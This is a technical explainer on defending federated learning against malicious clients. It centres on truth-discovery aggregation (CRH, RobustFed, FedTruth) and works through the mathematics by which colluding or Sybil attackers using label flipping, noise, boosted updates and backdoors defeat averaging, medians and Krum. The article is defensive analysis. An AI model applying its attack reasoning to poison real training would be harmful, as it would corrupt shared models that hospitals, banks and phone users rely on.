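# Truth discovery as a defence against malicious clients in federated learning

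## What goes wrong when federated learning has malicious clients and no validation data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

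The server never sees the data held by clients (the participating devices or organisations), so it cannot check that they trained honestly. A client under an attacker's control, which researchers call Byzantine, can send anything to the server and may coordinate with others. Most defences need either a majority of honest clients or a validation set, which is trusted data held by the server. Truth discovery, which estimates the right change to the model and each client's reliability together, is an attempt to do without a validation set.

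### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some clients, often at random, and sends them the current model $w^t$. Client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and ends with slightly different parameters $w_k^{t+1}$. It sends back its update $\delta_k = w_k^{t+1} - w^t$, a vector with one entry per parameter. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model, and starts the next round.

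McMahan and colleagues combined them with a weighted average, in which clients with more data count for more. Their rule, federated averaging or FedAvg, comes to

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta_k,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the round's clients hold between them. (The original paper averages whole models instead of updates. The weights sum to one, so the result is the same.)

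Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data are training a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. The fifth client wants the server to move the parameter by −10 instead, so it sends −54. The five updates now sum to −50, and their average is −10. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, one Byzantine client can make the result equal any vector it likes.

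The proof assumes that the attacker knows what everyone else sent. In practice a decent guess is enough, because any error in guessing the honest sum shrinks by a factor of five in the average. An attacker can also exploit FedAvg without this calculation, because clients report their own $n_k$. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, point out that a client can dominate the mean by declaring a large dataset.

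### What attackers send

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack untargeted if the attacker only wants a worse model, and targeted if the attacker wants particular mistakes and would prefer that everything else keep working. Five kinds of attack recur in the experiments on truth discovery.

Two of these attacks corrupt the client's training data but leave the training procedure unchanged, so the client computes its update the same way an honest client does. In label flipping, the client changes the labels on its examples but not the examples themselves. *RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2022) gives the example of cat pictures labelled "dog". The new label may be random, a fixed target, or a mirror image of the old one, so that with the digits 0 to 9, a 2 becomes a 7. In a noisy-data attack, the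 client adds noise to the examples and keeps the labels.

Other attackers tamper with the update rather than their training data. In the crudest attack, the client sends random noise drawn from a normal distribution or adds it to a real update. A client can also boost a real or malicious update by multiplying it by a large factor before sending it. With $n$ equally weighted clients, multiplying by $n$ cancels the division by $n$ in the average, so the attacker's model more or less replaces the shared one.

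A backdoor is a hidden rule that the attacker trains into the model. The model behaves normally until an input contains a certain trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign has a particular sticker. Attackers often boost backdoored updates so that the rule survives averaging.

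### Honest clients also disagree

Malicious updates would be easy to spot if honest updates were nearly identical. Honest updates are most alike when the clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every client's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, as if someone had shuffled one big dataset and divided it among them. Each client's loss (its measure of error on its own data) is then, on average, the loss over everyone's data, so honest updates differ only by chance.

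Real clients rarely hold a random sample of the overall data. One person's typing, for example, doesn't represent everybody's. McMahan and colleagues call such data non-IID and warn that a single client's loss may then be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Tertulino and colleagues used real admission records to simulate a deliberately uneven federation of ten hospitals. In one of their random splits, the share of patients who died ranged from 0.11% at one hospital to 10.5% at another. Two honest hospitals that far apart will pull the model in different directions. Fang and colleagues argue that this spread helps attackers hide, because a malicious update can fall within the range of honest ones.

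### Replacing the average

The standard defence keeps the training round unchanged but replaces the average with a statistic that is robust to outliers. Three such rules are baselines in almost every later experiment.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and keeps the middle one. In the example above, −54 falls at one end and the median is 1.0. As long as fewer than half of the values are malicious, at least one honest value lies at or below the median and at least one at or above it, so the attackers cannot move it outside the honest range. If more than half are malicious, the attackers can set the median themselves, as when three of the five clients send −54 and the median becomes −54.

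The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server discards a fixed share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both this rule and the median, and requires $\beta$ to be below one half, since otherwise no values would be left to average. With one value cut from each end, the example gives 0.97. The rule is safe while the attackers' share is no larger than $\beta$, because any malicious value that survives the cut must then have honest values on both sides. Three attackers out of five exceed any permissible $\beta$. With the same cut, three copies of −54 and honest values of 0.9 and 1.1 give an average of −35.7.

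Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole vectors, selects one client's update and discards the rest. With $n$ clients, of which the server assumes at most $f$ to be malicious, each update's score is the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins. Krum ignores more distant vectors because two colluding attackers could defeat a score that included the distances to all the other updates. One would send an enormous vector to shift the mean of all the vectors, and the other would send the shifted mean. The proof of Krum's robustness requires $2f+2<n$, which allows 48 attackers among 100 clients. Krum needs an honest majority because attackers who send identical vectors are at distance zero from one another. If there are enough of them to fill the neighbour list, their score is zero and Krum selects their vector.

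Statisticians measure this kind of limit by an estimator's breakdown point, the smallest share of its inputs that an adversary must control to push the result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971. The breakdown point of the average of $n$ values is $1/n$, because one bad input is enough. The median's is one half, and the trimmed mean's is roughly $\beta$. Krum's guarantee stops just short of one half, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) modifies the rule to cover every $f$ below $n/2$, which it describes as the optimal threshold. Liu, Shan and colleagues, in *LiD-FL*, put the general limit for robust rules of this kind at one half.

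The threshold is clear in practice. Tertulino and colleagues trained models across their ten hospitals to predict which patients would die, and from the tenth round added fake clients that trained on real records with inverted labels. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

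| Rule | 5 fake clients of 15 | 10 fake clients of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |

When one third of the clients were malicious, the robust rules were barely affected. When half were malicious, the rules did worse than FedAvg and far worse than chance, because the model had learned the inverted labels.

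A breakdown point describes the worst case, though, and some attacks by half the clients fail. When the ten fake clients instead sent random vectors, each with a lot of independent noise, Krum stayed at 0.897 and the median fell only to 0.792. With less noise, the median fell to 0.500. An attacker who knows the server's rule can choose whichever version of the attack works.

### How attackers get to half

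Assuming that most clients are honest may be reasonable for a consortium of ten known banks, but where anyone can join, an attacker can create fake clients until they outnumber the honest ones. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, defines a Sybil attack as one in which a malicious client creates multiple fake identities to gain disproportionate influence. The attacker does not have to break into any real client's system, and if opening an account costs almost nothing, outnumbering even a thousand honest clients costs little. Tertulino and colleagues note that a hospital consortium cannot tell from ten incoming updates whether they come from ten hospitals or from one adversary with ten accounts.

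Attackers can also outnumber honest clients in a round without adding any clients, even if they are a minority overall. Servers usually invite only a fraction of clients to each round, and the robust rules use only those clients' updates.

Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random. The number of malicious clients in the draw follows the hypergeometric distribution, which Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, use for this purpose. The chance of exactly $i$ is

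$$P(i) = \frac{\binom{40}{i}\binom{60}{10-i}}{\binom{100}{10}}.$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose $i$ of the 40 attackers and $10-i$ of the 60 honest clients, and the denominator counts all possible draws. Summing from $i=5$ to $i=10$ gives 36.1%. So in more than a third of rounds the attackers make up at least half of the clients that the server hears from. (They have six or more in 15.4% of rounds.)

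The risk accumulates over the many rounds of training. If each round has probability $P$ of such a draw and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one in $W$ rounds is $1-(1-P)^W$. Here that chance reaches 98.9% after ten rounds. With only 20 malicious clients in the hundred, the chance per round is about 2.5%, but the chance of at least one bad draw in 100 rounds is still 92%. Maric and Abbas note that a bad draw voids the rule's guarantee but does not necessarily ruin the model. Whether it does depends on what the attackers send that round and how far along the training is.

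Drawing 50 clients instead of 10 lowers the 36.1% to 3.3%. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) derives a sample size that is sufficient to keep attackers below half of the draw in every round. For 100 rounds and 99% confidence, the formula gives 21 clients per round if a tenth of the population is malicious, and all 100 if 40 of 100 are malicious. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) keeps the sample small and has the server reuse each absent client's last contribution, so that the robust rule always works on the whole population. This corrects for unlucky draws but doesn't help when most of the population is fake.

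Clients are also not always selected at random. Phones and satellites take part when they have a connection, and attackers can choose when to take part. If 20 of 100 clients are attackers who are always available, and each honest client is available a fifth of the time, a round will have 20 malicious participants and, on average, 16 honest ones.

### What a validation set would do

A server with trusted data of its own would not need to count heads. It could apply each update to the model, test the result on the validation set, and throw out any update that made the model worse. Or it could train on the trusted data itself and compare the clients' updates with its own, as in FLTrust, a well-known defence of this type. In both cases the standard of comparison comes from outside the clients, so it stays put however many of them are malicious. (Testing accuracy would still miss a well-made backdoor,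 since the model's answers on ordinary inputs remain correct.)

Validation data is hard to get because people use federated learning when the relevant records are private or cannot legally be moved. Tertulino and colleagues note that a server scoring updates from hospitals needs representative clinical data, which the federation was set up to avoid collecting. Fang and colleagues add that the server can hardly know how the clients' data are distributed, so it has no good way of telling whether a substitute dataset resembles them.

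Stand-in validation data may be good enough for some tasks, but McMahan and colleagues gave the poor fit of such data as a reason for using federated learning. People write text messages differently from Wikipedia articles, and the photos on their phones differ from the ones they post to Flickr. When clients' data are non-IID, a poor stand-in does harm, because an honest client whose data look nothing like the server's may score as badly as an attacker. A server without a suitable validation set has to judge clients by the updates they send.

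## How does truth discovery decide which clients to trust?

In truth discovery, the server gives a client more weight the closer its update is to the server's estimate of the right update. That estimate is a weighted average of the clients' updates, so the weights and the estimate depend on each other. The server starts with a guess, such as the plain average, then recalculates the weights and the estimate in turn until they stop changing. When some clients are malicious, two versions of this loop that differ only in the weight formula can produce very different weights and estimates.

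### From databases to federated learning

Truth discovery comes from data integration, the branch of database research that merges records from different sources. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Google search for the height of Mount Everest, which returned 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The survey takes Wikipedia's 29,029 as correct, but a majority vote would pick 29,035, the most frequent answer, because it treats all websites as equally reliable. Truth discovery estimates how reliable each source is from all the answers it gives. It treats an answer as true if reliable sources support it, and rates a source as reliable if it often gives such answers.

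Truth discovery needs to know which clients are reliable to estimate the truth, and needs the truth to judge which clients are reliable, so it usually estimates the two iteratively. *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2019) traces the iterative approach to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 published a method for estimating observers' error rates. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists websites, crowd sensing, health care and knowledge bases among the later applications.

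In crowdsourcing, where many people answer the same questions for a company or researcher, truth discovery is called truth inference. Tahmasebian (2021), in *Robust Crowdsourcing and Federated Learning under Poisoning Attacks*, uses the navigation app Waze as an example. Drivers report traffic, some of them carelessly, and the app has to work out which roads are blocked. A driver who wants an empty road can create fake accounts and report a jam there, which is the same Sybil attack that threatens federated learning.

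Tahmasebian and colleagues made the connection in RobustFed by treating each client as a worker and each model parameter as a question, or task. They illustrate the idea with three workers and five tasks. (The numbers come from an older example, in which three databases list the heights of five people in metres.)

| Task | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Average | Truth discovery | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
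| 1 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.61 | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.72 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.73 |

Worker 3's answers are wrong by 10 to 23 centimetres, which makes the average wrong by 3 to 7 centimetres, while truth discovery's estimates are wrong by at most 1 centimetre. The algorithm's only evidence that worker 3 is unreliable is that workers 1 and 2 gave similar answers on every task and worker 3's answers differed from theirs.

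### The CRH loop

The algorithm behind the table is CRH, short for Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data, which Tahmasebian and colleagues call PM. It comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*. Applied to federated learning, it looks for an estimated truth $\hat\delta$ and a reliability weight $r_k$ for each client that together solve

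$$\min_{\hat\delta,\,r}\ \sum_k r_k\, d(\hat\delta,\delta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k e^{-r_k}=1.$$

Here $\delta_k$ is client $k$'s update and $d$ measures its distance from the estimate. Distance from a client with a large weight adds a lot to the objective, so a good solution puts the estimate near the clients with large weights and gives small weights to clients far from it.

The exponential constraint stops the server from making the sum as low as it likes by choosing hugely negative weights. Requiring non-negative weights that add up to one would not be enough. As the CRH paper by Li and colleagues points out, the server could then reach the minimum of zero by giving one source all the weight and taking that source's answers as the truth. Any source would do, so an attacker's update would score as well as an honest one. The exponential constraint spreads the weight out because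 lowering one client's $r_k$ raises its term $e^{-r_k}$, so the other terms must shrink and other weights must rise.

CRH solves the problem in two alternating steps.

1. Keep the estimate fixed and find the best weights.
2. Keep the weights fixed and find the best estimate.

In the first step the distances $d_k = d(\hat\delta,\delta_k)$ are just numbers. Write $t_k = e^{-r_k}$, so that $r_k=-\log t_k$ and the constraint becomes $\sum_k t_k = 1$. The server now has to minimise $-\sum_k d_k \log t_k$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $t_k$ to zero gives

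$$-\frac{d_k}{t_k}+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t_k=\frac{d_k}{\lambda}.$$

The $t_k$ sum to one, so $\lambda$ must equal the total distance $\sum_j d_j$. Therefore

$$r_k=-\log\frac{d_k}{\sum_j d_j}.$$

A client's weight is the negative natural logarithm of its share of the total distance. A client with half the total distance gets a weight of 0.69, one with a tenth gets 2.30, and one with a hundredth gets 4.61.

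The second step depends on how the server measures distance. If $d$ is the squared distance, the best estimate is the weighted mean, $\hat\delta=\sum_k r_k\delta_k/\sum_k r_k$. If $d$ is the absolute distance between single numbers, the best estimate is the weighted median, the value with at most half of the total weight on either side. For squared distance, the CRH paper proves that the loop converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution overall.

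On the heights in the table, with plain distance and a weighted mean, the loop starts from the average answer for each task. Worker 1's answers lie 0.24 metres from these averages in total, worker 2's 0.28 and worker 3's 0.52. Their shares of the total distance are 23%, 27% and 50%, which give weights of 1.47, 1.31 and 0.69. With these weights, the estimate for the first task moves from 1.77 to 1.75 metres. The new estimates lie further from worker 3's answers, so its share of the distance grows and its weight falls again. Worker 3's share of the total weight falls from a third at the start to 20%, 10%, 4% and 2% after the first four passes. By then the largest error has dropped from 7 centimetres to 2.

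The truth-discovery column in the table is slightly better because it comes from CRH with the weighted median. Li and colleagues also used the databases' entries for each person's city, and ended with weights of 0.67, 0.41 and 0.01. The first source then has more than half of the weight, so the weighted median is always its answer. For a person called Joe, the first source gives the city as Washington, which is correct, and the other two give New York. A majority vote would give New York, but CRH chooses Washington because 0.67 is more than 0.41 plus 0.01. A minority can win on one question if it has gained enough weight by agreeing with other sources on other questions.

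### Three honest clients and two colluding attackers

The heights are an easy case because no other worker agrees with worker 3. Suppose instead that five clients are training a model with one parameter. Three honest clients send 0 and two colluding attackers send a large number $M$, so the average is $0.4M$. The server uses plain distance, logarithmic weights and a weighted mean, as in RobustFed (Tahmasebian et al.).

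From a start at the average, each honest client is at distance $0.4M$ and each attacker at $0.6M$, for a total of $2.4M$. An honest client's share is one sixth, which gives it a weight of $\log 6 \approx 1.79$, and an attacker's share is one quarter, for a weight of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The new estimate is

$$\frac{2\times 1.39}{3\times 1.79+2\times 1.39}\,M\approx 0.34M.$$

The next passes give $0.30M$, $0.28M$ and $0.27M$, and the estimate converges to $M/4$. There each honest client is at distance $M/4$ and each attacker at $3M/4$, for a total distance of $9M/4$. Each honest client's share of that total is one ninth and each attacker's is one third. Since $\log 9$ is twice $\log 3$, an honest client has twice the weight of an attacker. With three honest clients at weight 2 and two attackers at weight 1, the attackers have two eighths of the total weight, so the weighted mean stays at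 $M/4$.

The loop has reduced the attackers' influence from 40% to 25% and can't reduce it further. Because the estimate is a fixed fraction of $M$, the attackers can push it as far as they like by increasing $M$.

Worker 3 lost nearly all its influence under the same formula because a lone outlier accounts for almost all of the total distance, and minus the logarithm of a share close to one is close to zero. Two attackers at the same point each account for at most half of the total, so neither weight can fall below $\log 2\approx 0.69$, however far away they are. The honest clients' weights grow as the estimate approaches them, but only logarithmically. With 98 honest clients and two colluding attackers, the loop settles at about $0.0024M$. This is much better than the average, $0.02M$, but it still grows without limit as $M$ increases, so by the definition of the breakdown point this version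 fails at two clients out of a hundred.

The median is a better starting point than the average, and RobustFed uses it, but it doesn't solve the problem. On the line, the median lies exactly on the honest clients, so their distance is zero and their weight is infinite. Real updates have many parameters, though, and their coordinate-wise median almost never equals any client's whole update. If the estimate starts even a millionth of $M$ away from the three honest clients, the next pass moves it to $0.03M$, and from there it climbs to $M/4$.

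This example contradicts a theorem in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, where Ebron, Zhang and Yang present FedTruth, a related system that allows logarithmic weights among others. They state that as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the estimate is no further from the honest average than the largest distance between two honest clients. Here that distance is zero, but the estimate is off by $M/4$. One step of the proof wrongly assumes that the distance between an honest client and any other client is at most the largest distance between two honest clients, which is false when an attacker is far from everyone else.

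The outcome also depends on how CRH measures distance and combines the clients' values. Squared distance, the proper match for a weighted mean, penalises distant clients more and lowers the estimate to about $0.076M$, which still grows without limit as $M$ increases. The weighted median, the proper match for plain distance, gives 0 because the three honest clients hold more than half of the weight from the first pass onwards. The CRH paper recommends the weighted median for data with outliers.

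Li and colleagues also prefer to divide each distance by the largest one instead of by the total, to separate good sources from bad ones more sharply. The most distant source then has a weight of $-\log 1=0$. In the example both attackers are the most distant, so both drop out immediately and the estimate is 0. But the attackers can get around this if one sends $M$ and the other $10M$. Only the second then gets a weight of zero, and the loop settles at about $0.17M$. The second attacker acts as a decoy for the first, much as in the attack that led Blanchard and colleagues to ignore distant vectors in Krum.

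### Inverse-distance weights

Ebron and colleagues offer a second formula, in which a client's weight is one divided by its share of the total distance. The total cancels when the server normalises the weights, so the formula reduces to $r_k = 1/d_k$. Halving a client's distance doubles its weight, whereas the logarithmic formula would add only 0.69.

Take the same five clients and let the current estimate be $x$, somewhere between 0 and $M$. The three honest clients have a combined weight of $3/x$ and the two attackers $2/(M-x)$. The attackers' weight odds, meaning their combined weight divided by that of the honest clients, are therefore

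$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{x}{M-x}.$$

The estimate $x$ is a weighted mean of honest clients at 0 and attackers at $M$, so $x/(M-x)$ is the attackers' total weight divided by the honest clients' total weight. These are the attackers' odds from the previous pass. Each pass multiplies them by the number of attackers divided by the number of honest clients. With two attackers and three honest clients, the odds start at 2/3, fall to 4/9, 8/27 and 16/81, and approach zero. With three attackers and two honest clients, they start at 3/2, rise to 9/4, 27/8 and 81/16, and keep growing, so the attackers' share of the weight approaches 100%. The table gives the estimate as a fraction of $M$, starting from the average.

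| Pass | Logarithmic, 2 attackers of 5 | Inverse distance, 2 attackers of 5 | Inverse distance, 3 attackers of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

With equal numbers on both sides the factor is one, and the estimate stays wherever it started.

The inverse formula doesn't follow from the derivation that gave the logarithm. If one puts $1/p_k$ into FedTruth's objective in place of $-\log p_k$ and solves for the best $p_k$, the answer is proportional to the square root of the distance and not to the distance itself. Inverse-distance weights are, however, the exact recipe for an older problem, which is to find the point with the smallest total distance to a set of points:

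$$\min_v\ \sum_k \lVert v-\delta_k\rVert.$$

That point is the geometric median. At the minimum (provided it doesn't fall on one of the updates) the derivative is zero, so

$$\sum_k\frac{v-\delta_k}{\lVert v-\delta_k\rVert}=0,\qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad v=\frac{\sum_k \delta_k/\lVert v-\delta_k\rVert}{\sum_k 1/\lVert v-\delta_k\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side is an average of the updates weighted by inverse distance, but it contains the unknown $v$. Weiszfeld's algorithm puts the current guess for $v$ into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. These steps are the same as the truth-discovery loop with inverse-distance weights. Implementations guard against dividing by zero when the guess equals an update. *FedSECA* (2024), for example, replaces any distance below a small constant with that constant.

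The first equation also shows why a majority wins. Each term is a vector of length one, so each client pulls on the estimate with the same force at any distance. Three attackers at the same point pull with a force of 3, which two honest clients cannot overcome because their combined force is at most 2. Three honest clients at the same point outweigh two attackers in the same way, and the attackers gain nothing by moving further away. On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

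Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, used the geometric median in federated learning before RobustFed or FedTruth existed. They cite a bound on the damage that attackers can do. If the attackers have a share $\theta<1/2$ of the clients and every honest update lies within distance $R$ of the right one, the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}\,R$$

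of the right update. For a tenth of the clients this is $2.25R$, for 40% it is $6R$, and for 49% it is $51R$. At one half the denominator is zero and the bound disappears. The breakdown point is one half, the same as for the coordinate-wise median. Truth discovery with these weights is thus a robust aggregation rule of the kind that already existed, and it has the same limit.

The guarantee also holds only for the exact geometric median, which the loop approximates. Pillutla and colleagues describe their method as needing three times as much communication as ordinary averaging, and *FedSECA* runs Weiszfeld's algorithm for three passes. In the example, three passes starting from the average still leave the estimate at $0.16M$, which the attackers can make as large as they like. Running more passes or choosing a better starting point fixes this.

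### The first guess

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (2021) starts Weiszfeld's algorithm from the current model, so its first estimate is no change to the model. Suppose that three honest clients are at 0, two attackers are at 1,000, and the current model is at 1. After three passes the estimate is about 0.3, and it would be almost the same if the attackers were at a million.

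The same start delays defeat when attackers are in the majority. With three attackers against two honest clients, the odds grow by half in each pass but begin at about one in a thousand. After three passes the estimate has only reached 3.4. It crosses the halfway point on the 18th pass and then converges on the attackers. A server that stops early therefore gets a better answer than one that runs the loop to the end. (The attackers could adapt by sending something closer to the current model and repeating it every round.)

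With other formulas, the starting point determines the final result as well as how quickly the method reaches it. Meir and colleagues note that if the noise were Gaussian and the server knew each source's variance, the best average would weight each source by the inverse of its variance. Variance is an expected squared distance from the truth, so $r_k=1/d_k^2$ is a reasonable formula to try. Suppose two honest clients are at 0 and three attackers are at $M$. Each pass then squares the ratio of the attackers' total weight to the honest clients' total weight and multiplies it by 3/2. A ratio below 2/3 shrinks to zero, and a ratio above 2/3 grows without limit. The estimate therefore converges to the honest clients' value if it starts less than $0.4M$ from that value, and to the attackers' value if it starts further away.

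But the server needs a reason to start near the honest clients. The average of the five updates is $0.6M$ and the median is $M$, and starting from either leads the server to the attackers. The survey by Li and colleagues warns that most truth-discovery methods start with equal weights for all sources, so their results may rely on the majority. It cites a task in which 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of 18 systems.

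### Trust in agreement

*Empirical Bayes approach to Truth Discovery problems* (2022) distinguishes two ways of estimating how good a worker is. Supervised methods check the worker's answers against known true answers to some of the questions, while unsupervised methods compare the workers with one another. Truth discovery in federated learning is unsupervised, so a client's "reliability" measures how well it agrees with the rest.

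Meir and colleagues worked out when agreement is good evidence of accuracy. They call their result the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike and unhappy ones each unhappy in their own way. Let $f_i$ be worker $i$'s expected squared distance from the truth, and let $b_i$ be its bias, the average direction and size of its error. The expected squared distance between two workers whose errors are otherwise independent is

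$$f_i+f_j-2\langle b_i,b_j\rangle,$$

where the last term is the inner product of the two biases. If the workers have no bias in common, that term averages out, and a worker's mean distance from the others equals its own error plus a constant. The worker closest to the others is then the most accurate one, and the server can rank workers without knowing a single true answer.

Colluding attackers share a bias. In the example, each attacker's squared error is $M^2$ and its bias is $M$, so the expected squared distance between two attackers is $M^2+M^2-2M^2=0$, and they agree perfectly despite their error. With two attackers among five clients, an honest client's mean squared distance from the other four is $M^2/2$ and an attacker's is $3M^2/4$, so the honest clients still look better. With three attackers, these two values swap and the attackers look better. A server that has only the updates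 cannot distinguish this case from one in which the three clients at $M$ are honest and the two at 0 are attackers.

Database researchers ran into a milder form of this problem with websites that copy from one another. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, many methods assume that sources are independent and so tend to agree more often on true answers than on false ones. Some later methods look for copying and adjust the weights of the sources involved. Their main evidence is shared mistakes, because two careful sources would share many correct answers even without copying. Identifying mistakes requires an estimate of the truth, so these methods estimate the copying and the truth together, in another loop.

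The same survey lists ways researchers have given the loop a better start. Some used similarity among the sources, which is another measure of agreement. The others used questions with known answers or an outside source they already trusted, either of which would amount to a validation set in federated learning.

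## How well does it work when attackers are a minority?

In experiments with 10% to 40% malicious clients, truth discovery usually protected the model better than plain averaging, and often better than the median or Krum. But RobustFed's basic version did far worse than plain averaging when attackers flipped labels, and some backdoors succeeded completely against FedTruth unless the server used a distance measure suited to the attack.

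### RobustFed with three attackers in ten

Tahmasebian and colleagues posted RobustFed in 2021 and published it at the CIKM conference in 2022. They trained image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes and shoes) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), which have ten classes each. They divided the training images equally among the clients and assumed that the data were IID and that fewer than half of the clients were attackers.

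In the main experiment, the same ten clients took part in every round, three of them malicious. The attackers flipped labels, added noise to their images, or added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every parameter of their updates. The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST in per cent. A model that always predicts the same class scores 10%.

| Rule | No attack | Noise in updates | Flipped labels | Noisy images |
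|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 91.15 | 10.00 | 79.05 | 89.25 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.95 | 89.20 | 77.58 | 89.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.05 | 10.00 | 73.23 | 89.32 |
| Krum | 87.79 | 87.66 | 10.00 | 84.78 |
| RobustFed | 91.05 | 81.25 | 14.55 | 84.09 |
| RobustFed+ | 91.05 | 90.62 | 80.38 | 87.74 |
| RobustFed$_t$ | 91.07 | 84.59 | 83.52 | 89.00 |

RobustFed withstood noisy updates much better than FedAvg but not as well as the median. This fits the logarithmic formula, which still gives three attackers with distant updates a weight of about $\log 3\approx 1.1$ each.

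The trimmed mean's collapse is weak evidence against trimming in general, because Tahmasebian and colleagues discarded only two values at each end when there were three attackers. For about a quarter of the parameters, all three noise values fall on the same side of the honest ones, so one remains after trimming.

### Why the label flippers looked reliable

Plain RobustFed did worse against flipped labels than FedAvg, which has no defence. Its accuracy was 14.55% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 79.05% for FedAvg, and 11.40% on MNIST, compared with 94.58%. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that the attackers had higher reliability weights than the honest clients. Their explanation is that the attackers' updates were outliers that pulled the estimate towards themselves and so ended up close to it.

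A minority of attackers can end up closer to the estimate than the honest clients only if they pull it towards themselves and the honest clients also disagree with one another. Two attackers among five can pull the average 40% of the way towards themselves and still be further from it than the honest clients are.

Suppose that seven honest updates each miss the right update by an error of length 1, and that these errors are independent. With many parameters, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to one another. Three attackers all send the same update, which has an error of length $b$ in yet another direction. The squared distances from the plain average are then

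$$\text{honest: } 0.87+0.09\,b^2,\qquad \text{attacker: } 0.07+0.49\,b^2.$$

The attackers are closer to the average than the honest clients are whenever $b$ is less than $\sqrt2\approx 1.41$. The honest clients' errors are independent and largely cancel in the average, which leaves each honest client almost one unit away from it. The attackers' errors don't cancel because they are identical, so the average moves towards them. In the CIKM version, Tahmasebian and colleagues specify that all the attackers flipped labels in the same way, which would have made their updates unusually similar.

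This explains the ranking but not the size of the collapse. With $b=1$, the logarithmic weights raise the attackers' combined share only from 30% to about 33%, or 37% with squared distance. Even if the attackers had all the weight, relabelling one class as another should have caused the model to misclassify little more than that class, leaving accuracy on Fashion-MNIST around 80%.

Two details suggest what may have happened. The preprint's description of the attack can also mean that the attackers gave all their images the same label, which would produce a model with only one answer. Krum scored exactly 11.35% on MNIST under this attack, and 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are ones, so Krum's model probably answered "1" every time. (FedAvg also scored 11.35% when attackers added noise to their updates, so a model can end up there in other ways.)

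Tahmasebian and colleagues write that RobustFed$_t$, which uses the same weight formula, gave malicious clients weights close to zero. The printed formula cannot give three attackers such low weights at once, because their shares of the total distance cannot all exceed a third. The code could do so if it divided each distance by the largest one instead of the total, as Li and colleagues prefer in CRH. Under label flipping, the seven honest clients would then all have distances near the largest, so their weights would be near zero and the attackers would have nearly all the weight.

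### Dropping clients with unusual weights

RobustFed+ adds a filter after the server computes the reliabilities. It removes every client whose reliability is more than one standard deviation above or below the median. Removing only clients with low reliability would have kept the label flippers and removed honest clients.

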